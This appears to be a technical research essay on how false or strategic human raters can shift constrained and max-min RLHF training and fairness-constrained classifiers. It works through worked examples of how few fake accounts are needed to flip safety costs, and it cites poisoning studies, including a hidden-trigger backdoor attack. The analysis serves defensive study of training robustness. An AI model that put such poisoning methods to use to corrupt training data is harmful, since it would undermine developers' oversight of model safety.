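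The paper is about sampling error among honest raters, which shrinks as a developer collects more ratings. If an attacker keeps its 16.7% of the group, the error it causes remains, and more data from the same pool only makes the developer more confident in the wrong limit.

If some version of the model beats the limit by a margin ρ, then λ is at most the reward lost by switching from an unconstrained version to that one, divided by ρ. For example, suppose a very cautious version gives up 6 points of reward. If it beats the limit by 3 points, λ can't exceed 2, but if it beats the limit by only half a point, λ could be as high as 12. The raters behind a constraint can therefore have the most influence where the constraint is hardest to satisfy.

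### One limit for each group

When every group of raters has its own constraint, tightening the model's behavior is much easier than loosening it. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 honest raters into 20 groups of 50 and allows a type of answer only if no more than 30% of each group call it harmful.

Suppose 12 of the 50 members in every group object to an answer. That is 24%, so the answer is allowed. An attacker then adds ten accounts to one group (five would be enough to change the result), and all of them vote "harmful". Now 22 of that group's 60 members object, or 37%, and the model has to stop giving the answer to everyone, although the other 19 groups haven't changed their minds.

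The attacker needs many more accounts to loosen the limit. Suppose 17 of the 50 members in every group object to an answer. That is 34%, which is enough to block it. Ten false "safe" votes in one group lower the share there to 28% and satisfy that group's constraint, but the other 19 groups still block the answer. To unblock it, the attacker would need seven accounts in each of the 20 groups, or 140 in total, which is 12% of the enlarged pool.

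This protection depends on the groups agreeing. If only one group objects to an answer, perhaps because only its members recognize an insult, its constraint is the only one that binds. The same seven accounts can then loosen the model's behavior until it reaches the next-strictest group's limit. Developers give groups their own constraints mainly for cases like this, where a majority would miss or ignore the harm.

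Latham and Moharrami extend their result to several groups by multiplying each group's error by its own λ. A group whose limit doesn't bind has a λ of zero, so a small error in its ratings has no effect. A larger error can make the limit bind, which is how the five "harmful" accounts succeed.

### Three votes out of twenty

Safe RLHF has a single cost model instead of a constraint for each group. Here the attacker can do the most with responses that divide honest raters. Suppose 20 raters label a borderline kind of response and 12 of them call it harmful. The classification term of the cost model's loss is smallest when σ(C) equals the share of "harmful" labels, so on its own it gives a cost of

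C = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

If three of the 12 change their votes, the share falls to 45% and the cost becomes

C = log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

The response now counts as safe. Two changed votes would have brought it to exactly zero.

This calculation leaves out the ranking term, which would also affect the score. Dai and colleagues also penalized large scores in later rounds, which would pull both figures toward zero without changing their signs. Few datasets collect 20 labels for one response, but the votes could be spread over several similar responses, because a cost model tends to give them similar scores.

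*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports similarly narrow margins in chatbot rankings, where removing a handful of votes could reorder the leading models.

Changing three votes takes slightly more than three false accounts, because some of them replace people who would have voted "safe" anyway. If ten of the 60 accounts in the running example are false and a developer draws 20 raters at random, three or four of those raters will be false on average. The expected share of "harmful" votes then falls from 60% to 50%, and the cost falls to zero. With random assignment, about ten false accounts are therefore enough to bring this kind of response to the boundary.

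Clear cases are harder to reverse, but their costs can move more. If 19 of 20 raters call a response harmful, its cost is 2.94. If only 16 do, the response still counts as harmful, but its cost falls by 1.56 to 1.39, compared with a change of 0.61 in the borderline case. A constraint on average cost is affected by the size of the change, whether or not the cost changes sign.

### How the error reaches other prompts

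If the borderline kind makes up 10% of the model's outputs, a fall of 0.61 in its cost lowers the average measured cost by about 0.06, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. A model that was exactly at its limit is now 0.06 below it, and training can use that slack on any prompt. The achievable reward rises by about λ times 0.06, which is 0.12 if λ is 2. The actual gain is slightly smaller because λ falls as the limit loosens.

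The slack spreads because all the prompts share one λ. In the setting that Latham and Moharrami analyze, the best policy has an exact form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((reward − λ · cost) / η)

Here η is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When λ falls, every response that the constraint penalizes becomes more likely, on every prompt.

Suppose each of the remaining prompts has two possible answers, a risky one and a refusal, and the starting model gives them equally often. The risky answer has a reward 0.5 higher and a cost 0.4 higher than the refusal. With η = 0.3 and λ = 2, the trained model gives the risky answer 27% of the time. If the model gives the borderline responses as often as before, the spare 0.06 lets λ fall to about 1.44, and the risky answer's share rises to 44%, even though no ratings on these prompts changed.

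The same votes in the other direction would raise λ to about 2.9 and cut the risky answers to 10%. Each further unit of tightening lowers reward by more than the last, while each further unit of loosening raises it by less. For the same shift in average cost, an attacker that wants to make the model less useful therefore has more effect than one that wants to make it more permissive.

I assumed the borderline kind made up 10% of outputs to make the effect visible. At 0.1%, the slack would be 0.0006 and other prompts would hardly change. So an attack on a rare topic mostly affects that topic, while an attack on a common kind of response can affect everything else.

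Even without an attack, training with an average safety limit lets safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average harm score already met the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. After training with this average limit, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe.

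### Limiting every response

Rectified Policy Optimization, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, stops this trade by counting only positive costs:

minimize over the model, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ · average of max(cost, 0)

A response with a cost of −10 contributes zero, the same as one with a cost of −0.1, so it can't make up for a harmful response elsewhere. In each training batch, the algorithm uses only helpfulness to train on responses that the cost model scores as safe, and penalizes the rest according to their cost. The weight λ rises, up to a cap, as long as any response has a positive cost, and it never falls. It therefore no longer measures how much helpfulness the model would gain if the limit were loosened.

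The method raised the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that the Peking University team's cost model scored as safe from 44% to 96%, compared with 91% for the released Safe RLHF model. With Llama3.2-3B, a newer model, the method reached 91% and Safe RLHF 77%. GPT-4o, judging responses to mostly different prompts, gave both methods lower ratings. It rated 72% of the new Alpaca-7B model's responses safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF. The improvement looks real, but a good score from the cost model doesn't guarantee one from another judge.

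Rectified Policy Optimization limits the damage from false ratings to the affected prompt but doesn't prevent it. If three votes move the borderline response from 0.41 to −0.20, no other prompt gains any slack, but the response loses its whole penalty. Under an average limit, training would still favor a refusal with a cost of −3 over this response, to a degree that depends on λ. Rectified Policy Optimization treats the two as equally safe and picks the more helpful one. The sign of a score, which had no special importance under the average limit, now determines whether a response is penalized at all.

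Clearly harmful responses are better protected, because a response whose cost falls from 2.94 to 1.39 is still penalized, and λ keeps rising while the model continues to give it. Raters can also tighten the constraint. If they falsely label a borderline response "harmful", that response is penalized, and very safe answers to other prompts can't offset the penalty. The model may stop giving that harmless kind of answer, but the objective doesn't require it to become more cautious elsewhere.

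A third option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's costs with the starting model's at each point in the distribution, from the safest responses to the most harmful. The developer chooses the weight of each point. One version counts only the highest-cost responses, so lower scores among mild ones create no slack. The borderline responses would matter only if they were among the highest-cost responses the model still gives, which could happen once it has stopped giving clearly harmful ones.

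The cost model that supplied the training signal rated 97% of that version's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini picked that version over Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The version also lost some helpfulness, and like the other methods, it relies on raters to decide what counts as harmful.

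The table gives the derived results for an attacker with 1% of the pool.

| Combining rule | Direction of possible manipulation | Dependence on group size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the whole pool | Either way, by at most 1 percentage point | None |
| Average within the subgroup | Either way, by at most 16.8 points when r = 5% | Strong: the limit is ε/((1 − ε)r + ε) |
| One constraint per group, all binding | Tightens the model for everyone; loosens only that group's own constraint | Strong, and each group's error counts λ times |
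| One cost model with a limit on average cost | Either way, and the effect spreads to other prompts | Depends on how many people rate each kind of response and how common that kind is |
| One cost model with a limit on every response | Either way, mainly for borderline responses, with no slack for other prompts | Depends on how many people rate each kind of response |

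## What fairness constraints show about corrupted minority data

These results are derivations, but researchers have measured a similar effect in classifiers that have to treat groups equally, such as a bank's model for predicting which loan applicants will repay. Data about the smaller group helps determine how such a model treats everyone. These classifiers are the best-studied case of a small group's data constraining a whole model, because they are small enough to retrain a hundred times and their test data records what actually happened, which makes the damage from false data easy to measure.

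Most of this work uses one of three constraints:

- **Demographic parity:** the model approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** among applicants who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** the model satisfies equal opportunity and also approves the same share of each group among applicants who would not repay.

The fairness gap is the difference between the groups in these rates. For equalized odds, it is the larger of the two differences.

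*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how false labels interact with such a constraint. Five men and five women apply for loans. A classifier with no constraint gets all ten right but approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. A classifier that has to approve equal shares of men and women gets eight right. An attacker then changes the labels of two men from "repays" to "does not repay". After retraining, the unconstrained classifier gets nine right and the constrained one gets six.

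### Choosing which records to add

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran the experiment on real data. They used COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend, and Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression models under equalized odds between two racial groups in COMPAS and between men and women in Adult.

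In the more restricted of the two attacks, the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add to the training data, without altering them. It knows the clean training data, the training method and the constraint. The table shows the results on COMPAS, averaged over 100 runs, when the added records equal 10% of the clean data. They then make up 9.1% of all the training data, which is the corruption rate ε.

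| Largest gap allowed in training | Test gap, clean | Test gap, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 87.4% | 71.6% |

The attack did more damage when the constraint was tighter. On clean test data, the constrained models even became less fair than the unconstrained one. They had met the constraint in training, but the training set misrepresented the smaller group. Adding the same number of randomly chosen records raised the gap only to 0.11 under the 0.01 limit and to 0.13 under exact fairness, so most of the damage came from the attacker's choice of records.

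Most of the added records were in the smallest subgroup, the smaller racial group with its rarer label. That subgroup had about 152 records in the clean training data. The attacker added 211 records in total, which would have made up 58% of the subgroup if all of them had been in it.

The unconstrained model could ignore such records, and it got nearly all of them wrong. The model with a limit of 0.01 couldn't ignore them, because its error rates had to match across groups. It fitted about 20% of the added records, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many. Its accuracy also fell more on the majority than on the minority, whereas the unconstrained model's accuracy fell more on the minority.

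The way Chang and colleagues filtered their data probably made these effects larger. Logistic regression gets only about 67% of the original COMPAS records right, so they first removed the 40% of records that a preliminary model fitted worst, which raised accuracy to 94%. The removed records made up 80% of the attacker's pool. They are genuine, but they contradict the pattern in the remaining data, so adding them is much like adding false labels. Letting the attacker also change labels raised the largest gap only from 0.53 to 0.55. The filtering also shrank the smallest subgroup from about 16% of the data to 7%, which made it easier to outnumber. It is unknown how far the same attack would move a model trained on unfiltered COMPAS data.

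On the Adult dataset, where the researchers removed only 10% of the records, choosing genuine records had a much smaller effect. The gap rose from 0.04 to 0.07 under the 0.01 limit and from 0.03 to 0.19 under exact fairness. The attacker's pool ran out of women with high incomes, the smallest subgroup, before the attack was complete.

False labels did more damage on Adult, even when the attacker picked records at random and reversed their labels. This raised the gap to 0.24 under both constraints, but only from 0.07 to 0.08 without a constraint. The size of the smallest subgroup probably explains this too. The clean training data had about 400 women with high incomes, and random flipping would have added about 420 women falsely labeled as having high incomes. On COMPAS, where random flipping barely changed the gap, the same calculation gives 34 false records compared with 152 genuine ones.

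Of these attacks, random flipping on the Adult dataset is the most similar to what false raters do, since raters supply labels and usually don't choose the items. It also requires no knowledge of the model. But the corruption rate was 9%, compared with 1% in the rater example.

### Two worlds that look the same

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that no training method can prevent all of this damage. They use the malicious-noise model from 1985, which Blum and colleagues also use. In this model, the attacker gains control of each record in a clean dataset independently with probability ε, and can replace the controlled records with anything. The attacker knows the true distribution, the rest of the data and the training method. The developer sees only the corrupted dataset.

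In this model, chance determines which records the attacker controls, much as it determines which items false accounts receive when items are assigned at random. An attacker who could bribe the most useful honest raters would be closer to a stronger model called nasty noise, in which the attacker picks the records to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models for efficient learning without fairness constraints. They are equivalent if a method has to work for every data distribution. For a known distribution, nasty noise can be far harder to tolerate, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

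The proof in Konstantinov and Lampert constructs two possible worlds that the attacker can make look identical. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of loan applicants and the attacker controls 1% of the records. Nearly all majority applicants repay, and most minority applicants don't. Two rare kinds of applicant, X and Y, each make up about 0.5% of the total. In the first world, X applicants are minority members who repay and Y applicants are majority members who don't. In the second world, X and Y are reversed. The developer has to choose between a classifier that approves X and rejects Y and one that does the opposite.

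In each world, the attacker uses the records it controls to add X and Y applicants as they would appear in the other world. Half the X applicants now look like minority members who repay and half look like majority members who don't, and the same is true of Y. Both worlds now produce the same data, so any training method has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of them.

The right classifier approves about 10% of the minority, and the wrong one approves none of it. Choosing wrongly raises the overall error by only about one percentage point, but it raises the fairness gap by

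min{ε / (2r(1 − r)(1 − ε)), 1}

where r is the minority's share of the data. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the increase is about 0.11. If the two groups were the same size, it would be 0.02. For a 5% minority, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, when ε is about 8.7%.

More data doesn't help, because the two worlds would look the same even in an infinite dataset. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) analyzes a different limit, which applies even without an attacker because the makeup of a finite sample varies by chance.

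The attacker can also avoid the small loss of accuracy. In a second construction, the developer's classifier has the best possible accuracy, but its fairness gap is ε/(2r) larger than necessary, or 0.10 with the same numbers. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Equal opportunity is more vulnerable than demographic parity because the attack's effect depends on the share of the data that is both in the minority and labeled as repaying. If half the minority repays, that share is 2.5%, and the first bound rises to about 0.20.

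These are worst cases, because Konstantinov and Lampert designed the worlds and the two available classifiers to make the proof work. Even the right classifier in this example has a gap of 0.89. Real developers have more classifiers to choose from, including some that are fair on any data because they approve everyone or no one.

The paper also gives an upper limit on the damage. If a developer minimizes error plus λ times the fairness gap, the attacker can worsen that total by an amount of order

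ε + λ · ε/r

and no method can guarantee a better order. The small group's error counts λ times, as it does in constrained RLHF, although here the developer fixes λ in advance. The constants are too large to be of practical use, however. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the guarantee allows the gap to grow by 1.5, when no gap can exceed 1.

### What randomizing can repair

A developer who must choose from a fixed list of classifiers may have to make a drastic change to correct a small error. For example, false records could make the best classifier look slightly unfair, when the only one on the list that still looks fair approves everyone. Blum and colleagues avoid this by letting the classifier randomize. With some probability, it outputs a random decision instead of its usual one, so the developer can adjust each group's approval rate by exactly the amount needed.

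For example, suppose the best classifier approves half of each group. An attacker who controls 1% of the data adds minority applicants whom this classifier approves, and the minority's approval rate appears to rise from 50% to 58%. To bring the apparent rate back to 50%, the developer rejects 14% of the minority applicants whom the classifier would have approved. That changes the decision for 7% of the minority but only 0.36% of all applicants.

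The attacker can move the rate further in a smaller group, but correcting the rate then affects fewer people, and the two effects cancel. Under demographic parity, accuracy falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ε), or about 2% here, however small the group is. Even without a fairness constraint, malicious noise can reduce accuracy by an amount of order ε.

Most of the harm falls on the minority. In the example, its true approval rate is now about 43%, while the majority's is still 50%. The classifier is fair only on the corrupted data, which is all Blum and colleagues require. The lower bound on lost accuracy in Konstantinov and Lampert is also of order ε, although Blum and colleagues present their result as an improvement on a constant loss in that earlier paper, meaning one that doesn't shrink as ε does. The more serious damage in the earlier paper was to fairness, and randomizing doesn't guarantee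 fairness on clean data.

Equal opportunity is harder to protect because it depends on the labels. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, half of each group would repay, and the developer has a perfect classifier. The attacker uses its 1% to add minority applicants who look exactly like the ones who won't repay, but labels them "repays". The classifier rejects these added applicants, so it seems to reject about 17% of the minority applicants who would repay.

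The developer can equalize the rates by approving the minority applicants who won't repay, which misclassifies 5% of all applicants, or by rejecting 17% of the majority applicants who would repay, which misclassifies nearly 8%. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In general, the loss is of order √ε, where ε is the corruption rate, and no method can guarantee a better order. At this order, reducing the corruption rate by a factor of 100 reduces the loss only by a factor of 10.

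Under equalized odds, the loss may not shrink at all. If the minority's share of the data is no larger than ε, the attacker can add a copy of every minority record with the opposite label. The data then no longer distinguishes minority applicants who will repay from those who won't, so any classifier approves the same share of those labeled "repays" and those labeled "does not repay". Equalized odds requires it to approve that same share of majority applicants, whether or not they would repay. If half the majority would repay, the classifier misclassifies half the majority, even though their data is almost untouched.

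The constrained models in Chang and colleagues were already randomized, so their collapse on COMPAS under equalized odds is consistent with this result.

The table gives the worst-case loss of accuracy for the constraints that Blum and colleagues analyzed, with randomizing allowed.

| Constraint | What it requires | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Order ε |
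| Calibration | Predicted probabilities that match actual frequencies in each group | Order ε |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among those who would repay | Order √ε |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among those who would repay and among those who would not | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Equal repayment rates among approved applicants | Constant |
| Minimax error | The lowest possible error for the worst-off group | Constant |

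Calibration holds up well because the developer can recalibrate each group separately, so false records about the minority don't affect predictions for the majority. When Blum and colleagues also required both groups to receive the same mix of predictions, the loss became constant again.

### Poisoning without a fairness constraint

Small groups can be vulnerable to false data even when the model has no fairness constraint. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much false data it takes to make a classifier misjudge at least half of a chosen subgroup. The amount varied widely between subgroups of the Adult dataset. Subgroups were easier to attack when a model that misjudged them fitted the clean data almost as well as the original model did. A group's size therefore only partly predicts its risk.

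Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, also attacked unconstrained models. On COMPAS, they increased the difference in approval rates between men and women by about 0.77 for three of four classifier types. But to do this they added as many false records as the dataset already contained, a corruption rate of 50%, and accuracy fell by 28 to 42 percentage points. A developer would notice a drop that large, and an attacker with a few accounts could not cause it.

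A more relevant attack used only 1% false data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that help minorities without data on who belongs to them. One such method trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The attacker added images with a hidden trigger and a false label, so that the finished model would misclassify any image containing the trigger.

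On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the method gave extra weight to 96.7% of the images in the smallest genuine group and 99.9% of the false images. The trigger then worked 97.7% of the time. When the researchers stopped the method from giving the false images extra weight, the trigger worked 0.3% of the time.

That experiment has no fairness constraint, but the cause is similar to the one in Chang and colleagues' paper. An ordinary model can get a few unusual records wrong with little effect on its overall error. Giving those records extra weight, or requiring equal error rates for their group, pushes the model to fit them, which helps both a neglected minority and an attacker.

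### From classifiers to language models

The two-worlds argument also applies to ratings. Suppose a developer knows that ten of the 60 accounts in the subgroup that judges harm are false, but not which ten, and 30 of the 60 call a response harmful. Those 30 votes could come from 30 of the 50 honest members, with every false account voting "safe", or from 20 honest members and all ten false accounts. Most honest members consider the response harmful in the first case and safe in the second, but the developer sees the same vote. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not show which case is true. The developer needs other information, such as a trusted set of labels or evidence about individual raters.

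Like equalized odds, a binding safety constraint prevents a model from ignoring unusual data. But a safety constraint usually sets a maximum cost, while a fairness constraint requires two groups to match. A language model can stay within the maximum by refusing more often, just as a classifier can satisfy any of the three fairness constraints by rejecting everyone.

Language models sample their responses from a probability distribution, so they already have some of the flexibility that Blum and colleagues give to classifiers. Under an average cost limit, a small error in the limit changes the probabilities gradually. A constraint on every response behaves more like a fixed list of classifiers, because a response can lose its whole penalty when its score crosses zero. This is only an analogy, since the theorems concern yes-or-no decisions and don't cover a cost model that carries errors from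 one prompt to another.

None of these studies trained a language model under a safety constraint, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. The most useful test would repeat Chang and colleagues' comparison with two language models trained on the same corrupted ratings, one with a constraint and one without. The attacker should also know much less than the attacker in their study did, because a rater sees only some of the items and may not know how the developer will use the answers.

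## Training for the worst-off group and the incentive to misreport

Researchers have trained language models with the max-min objective, which gives a small group's ratings similar power by prioritizing the least satisfied group. The aim is to stop a majority from outvoting a minority, but the objective also gives every group a reason to appear less satisfied than it is.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

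*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first considers a developer who fits one reward model to everyone's preference pairs. The model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose 90% of raters belong to a group that picks response A over response B 80% of the time, and the other 10% pick A only 10% of the time. The fitted probability is 73%, close to the large group's 80% and far from the small group's 10%. The paper proves that a model trained this way must serve a small group less well than a model trained for that group alone. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of raters shrinks.

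In a simulation with GPT-4 playing the raters, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when both groups were the same size. When the other group was ten times larger, its accuracy on that first group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with one per group. The developer fixes the number of groups, and the algorithm sorts raters by their choices, without asking them who they are. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model makes that rater's choices most probable, then refits each model to the choices of the raters assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. With 60 simulated raters from two groups, the algorithm had placed every rater in the right group after the fourth round.

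The AI model then trains on the objective

maximize over the model: (lowest group's average reward) − β · (drift from the starting model)

where β sets the penalty for drift. At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward, finds the lowest, and updates the model to raise it. When another group becomes the lowest, training switches to that group.

The published gains are smaller than they first appear. For one pair of groups, the max-min model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second, while a model trained on a 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the max-min model seems to have trained on equal groups. A single reward model trained on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%, so a fairer estimate of the second group's gain is 8 percentage points rather than 15. The test used only 50 prompts.

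Later work also finds that averaging hurts some groups. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The test was small, with 971 comparisons, and did not train a language model. The paper calls one group the majority, but all three had 20 raters, so the test is better evidence of harm from mixing incompatible preferences than of harm from being outnumbered.

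In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that adapts its responses to the user's group, with a guarantee that holds for every group at once. In tests on human coffee ratings and AI-generated ratings, it served every group better than group-blind methods did. Under this design, false ratings in one group should mainly affect the responses that group gets, whereas under a max-min objective they can affect the responses everyone gets.

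### What a group gains by exaggerating

Suppose 950 raters form a general group and 50 form a small one. The model can answer medical questions fully or cautiously. On a scale from 0 to 10, the general group rates full answers 8 and cautious ones 4, while the small group rates them 5 and 8. If the model gives full answers a fraction p of the time, the general group's average satisfaction is 4 + 4p and the small group's is 8 − 3p. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at p = 4/7.

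| What the small group reports | Full answers | General group's satisfaction | Small group's true satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth (5 for full, 8 for cautious) | 57% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0 for full, 8 for cautious | 33% | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 0 for full, 4 for cautious | 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In the last row, the small group appears less satisfied than the large one at every mix except p = 0, where the two appear equally satisfied. Training therefore follows the small group's ratings alone, and the model never gives a full answer. To get this result, the group has to give poor ratings even to answers it likes. Averaging over all 1,000 raters would have produced full answers every time, whether or not the small group exaggerated.

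A few false accounts can have a similar effect. If ten join the group's 50 honest members and rate everything 0, the group's reported average falls by a sixth, and the share of full answers drops from 57% to 41%. The drop would be the same if the general group had a million raters.

MaxMin-RLHF could make matters worse, because it forms groups from the ratings. If the developer asks for two groups and the false accounts rate more distinctively than the honest minority, the algorithm might give the false accounts their own group and merge the minority with the majority. The attacker would then control a whole group instead of a sixth of one. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments had no false raters.

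Raters have less room to exaggerate with preference pairs than with scores out of ten. But a max-min objective has to compare groups' levels of satisfaction, which pairs don't measure, so the developer must choose a zero point for each group's satisfaction. Suppose two groups prefer different responses, and each chooses its favorite over the other response 73% of the time. If each group's zero is its satisfaction with its favorite, the model gives each response half the time. If the small group then starts choosing its favorite 98% of the time, the model gives that response 80% of the time. If each zero is instead halfway between the group's satisfaction with the two responses, the same exaggeration doesn't change how often the model gives each one.

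*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states that the worst-off group is always the one with the least sharply defined preferences. Exaggeration would then seem to be self-defeating, because a group that chose more firmly would tend to lose that position. But the claim can't be true wherever zero is set on each group's scoring scale, because subtracting 100 from all of a group's scores makes it the worst-off group without changing how sharp its preferences are.

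### Why no method fully removes the incentive

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misstating their preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In the paper's example, response A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. With honest ratings, the method picks A, because its lowest value is higher. If the first rater pretends that A is worth 0, the method picks B, and that rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model could mix the two responses, the same false rating would make it give B four times out of seven, raising the first rater's satisfaction to only 0.64.

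The same paper shows that raters can also manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes average satisfaction using deliberately cautious estimates. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce total satisfaction from nearly the maximum to nearly zero while gaining almost nothing. In this case, all the other raters mildly want a feature that response A has, while the strategic rater wants a feature that response B has only a trace of. B also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that third feature, the strategic rater makes the method choose B.

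This example depends on the honest raters having such mild preferences that their combined strength only equals the strongest preference the method lets one person express. A lower limit on how strong a preference each rater can express would prevent it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the collapse only for Pessimistic Social Welfare and don't show that one rater could do as much damage under MaxMin-RLHF.

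They also prove that, unless the problem has some special structure, any strategyproof method with k raters will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election in which the responses are the candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always elect one particular voter's favorite. Suppose that favorite is worth 1 to that voter and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. The rule still elects the favorite, which with ten raters gives about a tenth of the achievable satisfaction. A method that chooses at random does no better in the worst case.

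### Counting direction and ignoring strength

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by adding assumptions and using a median. Their algorithm fits a separate reward model to each rater's choices. Each reward model assigns weights to known features of a response, such as its length or caution, and the algorithm takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, it computes a plausible range for each rater's weights, scores each candidate model by the lowest median satisfaction within those ranges, and picks the one with the highest score.

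The guarantee requires rewards to be weighted sums of those features. It also assumes the developer can set each feature independently, for example by making responses more cautious without making them longer. Finally, each rater's judgments must cover a broad enough range of responses to determine the rater's preferences about any model that a false report could produce.

If the weights were known exactly, the best model would push each feature as far as possible in the direction of the median weight. A majority of raters would therefore decide each feature's direction, and a rater would gain nothing by overstating a weight. When the weights are estimated, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

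Even with honest raters, the method can lose satisfaction of order

√(f/k) + k · √(f/n)

where f is the number of features, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data covers good responses. The first term falls as raters join, but the second rises unless each of them also makes more comparisons. On this bound, the second term is no larger than the first only when n is at least k³. For 60 raters, that is 216,000 comparisons each. The method may do much better than its bound, but the bound itself offers little assurance for a real rating project.

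A more serious problem for minorities is that the first term relies on the median and the average converging as the number of raters grows. They do converge if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average. But suppose 95 raters mildly want less caution, with a weight of −1, and five strongly want more, with a weight of +30. The average is +0.55 and the median is −1, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't bring them together. Ignoring how strongly raters feel protects the majority from exaggeration, but it also discards the information a max-min objective is meant to use.

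Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a similar trade-off. They prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice between two responses separately and counts only which one each rater prefers. Ordinary pooled RLHF meets this condition if raters always give the same answer to the same pair and the trained model chooses between the same pairs they compared. In practice, a rater who would honestly pick A 73% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time. A chatbot also chooses among many possible responses, so raters may benefit from ranking a strong rival to their favorite below weaker responses. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe preference training as an implicit Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank and is vulnerable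 to this tactic.

One strategyproof rule in that family follows the preferences of a randomly chosen rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all the achievable satisfaction when a few people care intensely about an outcome and most slightly prefer the opposite. In four datasets of human preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, the loss was limited because preferences rarely followed that pattern.

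They also tested setting a minimum satisfaction level for each person, using the preferences of 2,387 raters of AI responses. Without a minimum, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. A minimum prevented this but lowered average satisfaction, and a small number of raters accounted for the decrease. With a minimum, the best model gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. That weight is a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained RLHF. A max-min objective amounts to setting the minimum at the highest level everyone can reach. A few raters who falsely report extreme preferences could presumably get the same extra weight.

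### Giving accurate raters more weight

Some 2026 work makes honesty worthwhile by linking a rater's influence to their record, an alternative to paying for accurate ratings. In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, raters report how likely it is that one of two responses is correct, for example about whether a road is congested. The platform later checks the answer against road sensors and updates each rater's weight:

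new weight = old weight · (1 − α · average squared error)

Here α controls how quickly weights change. Reporting one's actual belief minimizes the expected squared error, so lying costs influence.

Small changes to such a rule can reward lying. Suppose the platform gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 above that. A rater who is 60% sure of an answer expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting that honestly. Claiming to be 80% sure raises the expected weight to 0.6. Hao and Duan also prove that estimating reliability from agreement between raters doesn't ensure truthful reporting, because raters can gain weight by copying the majority.

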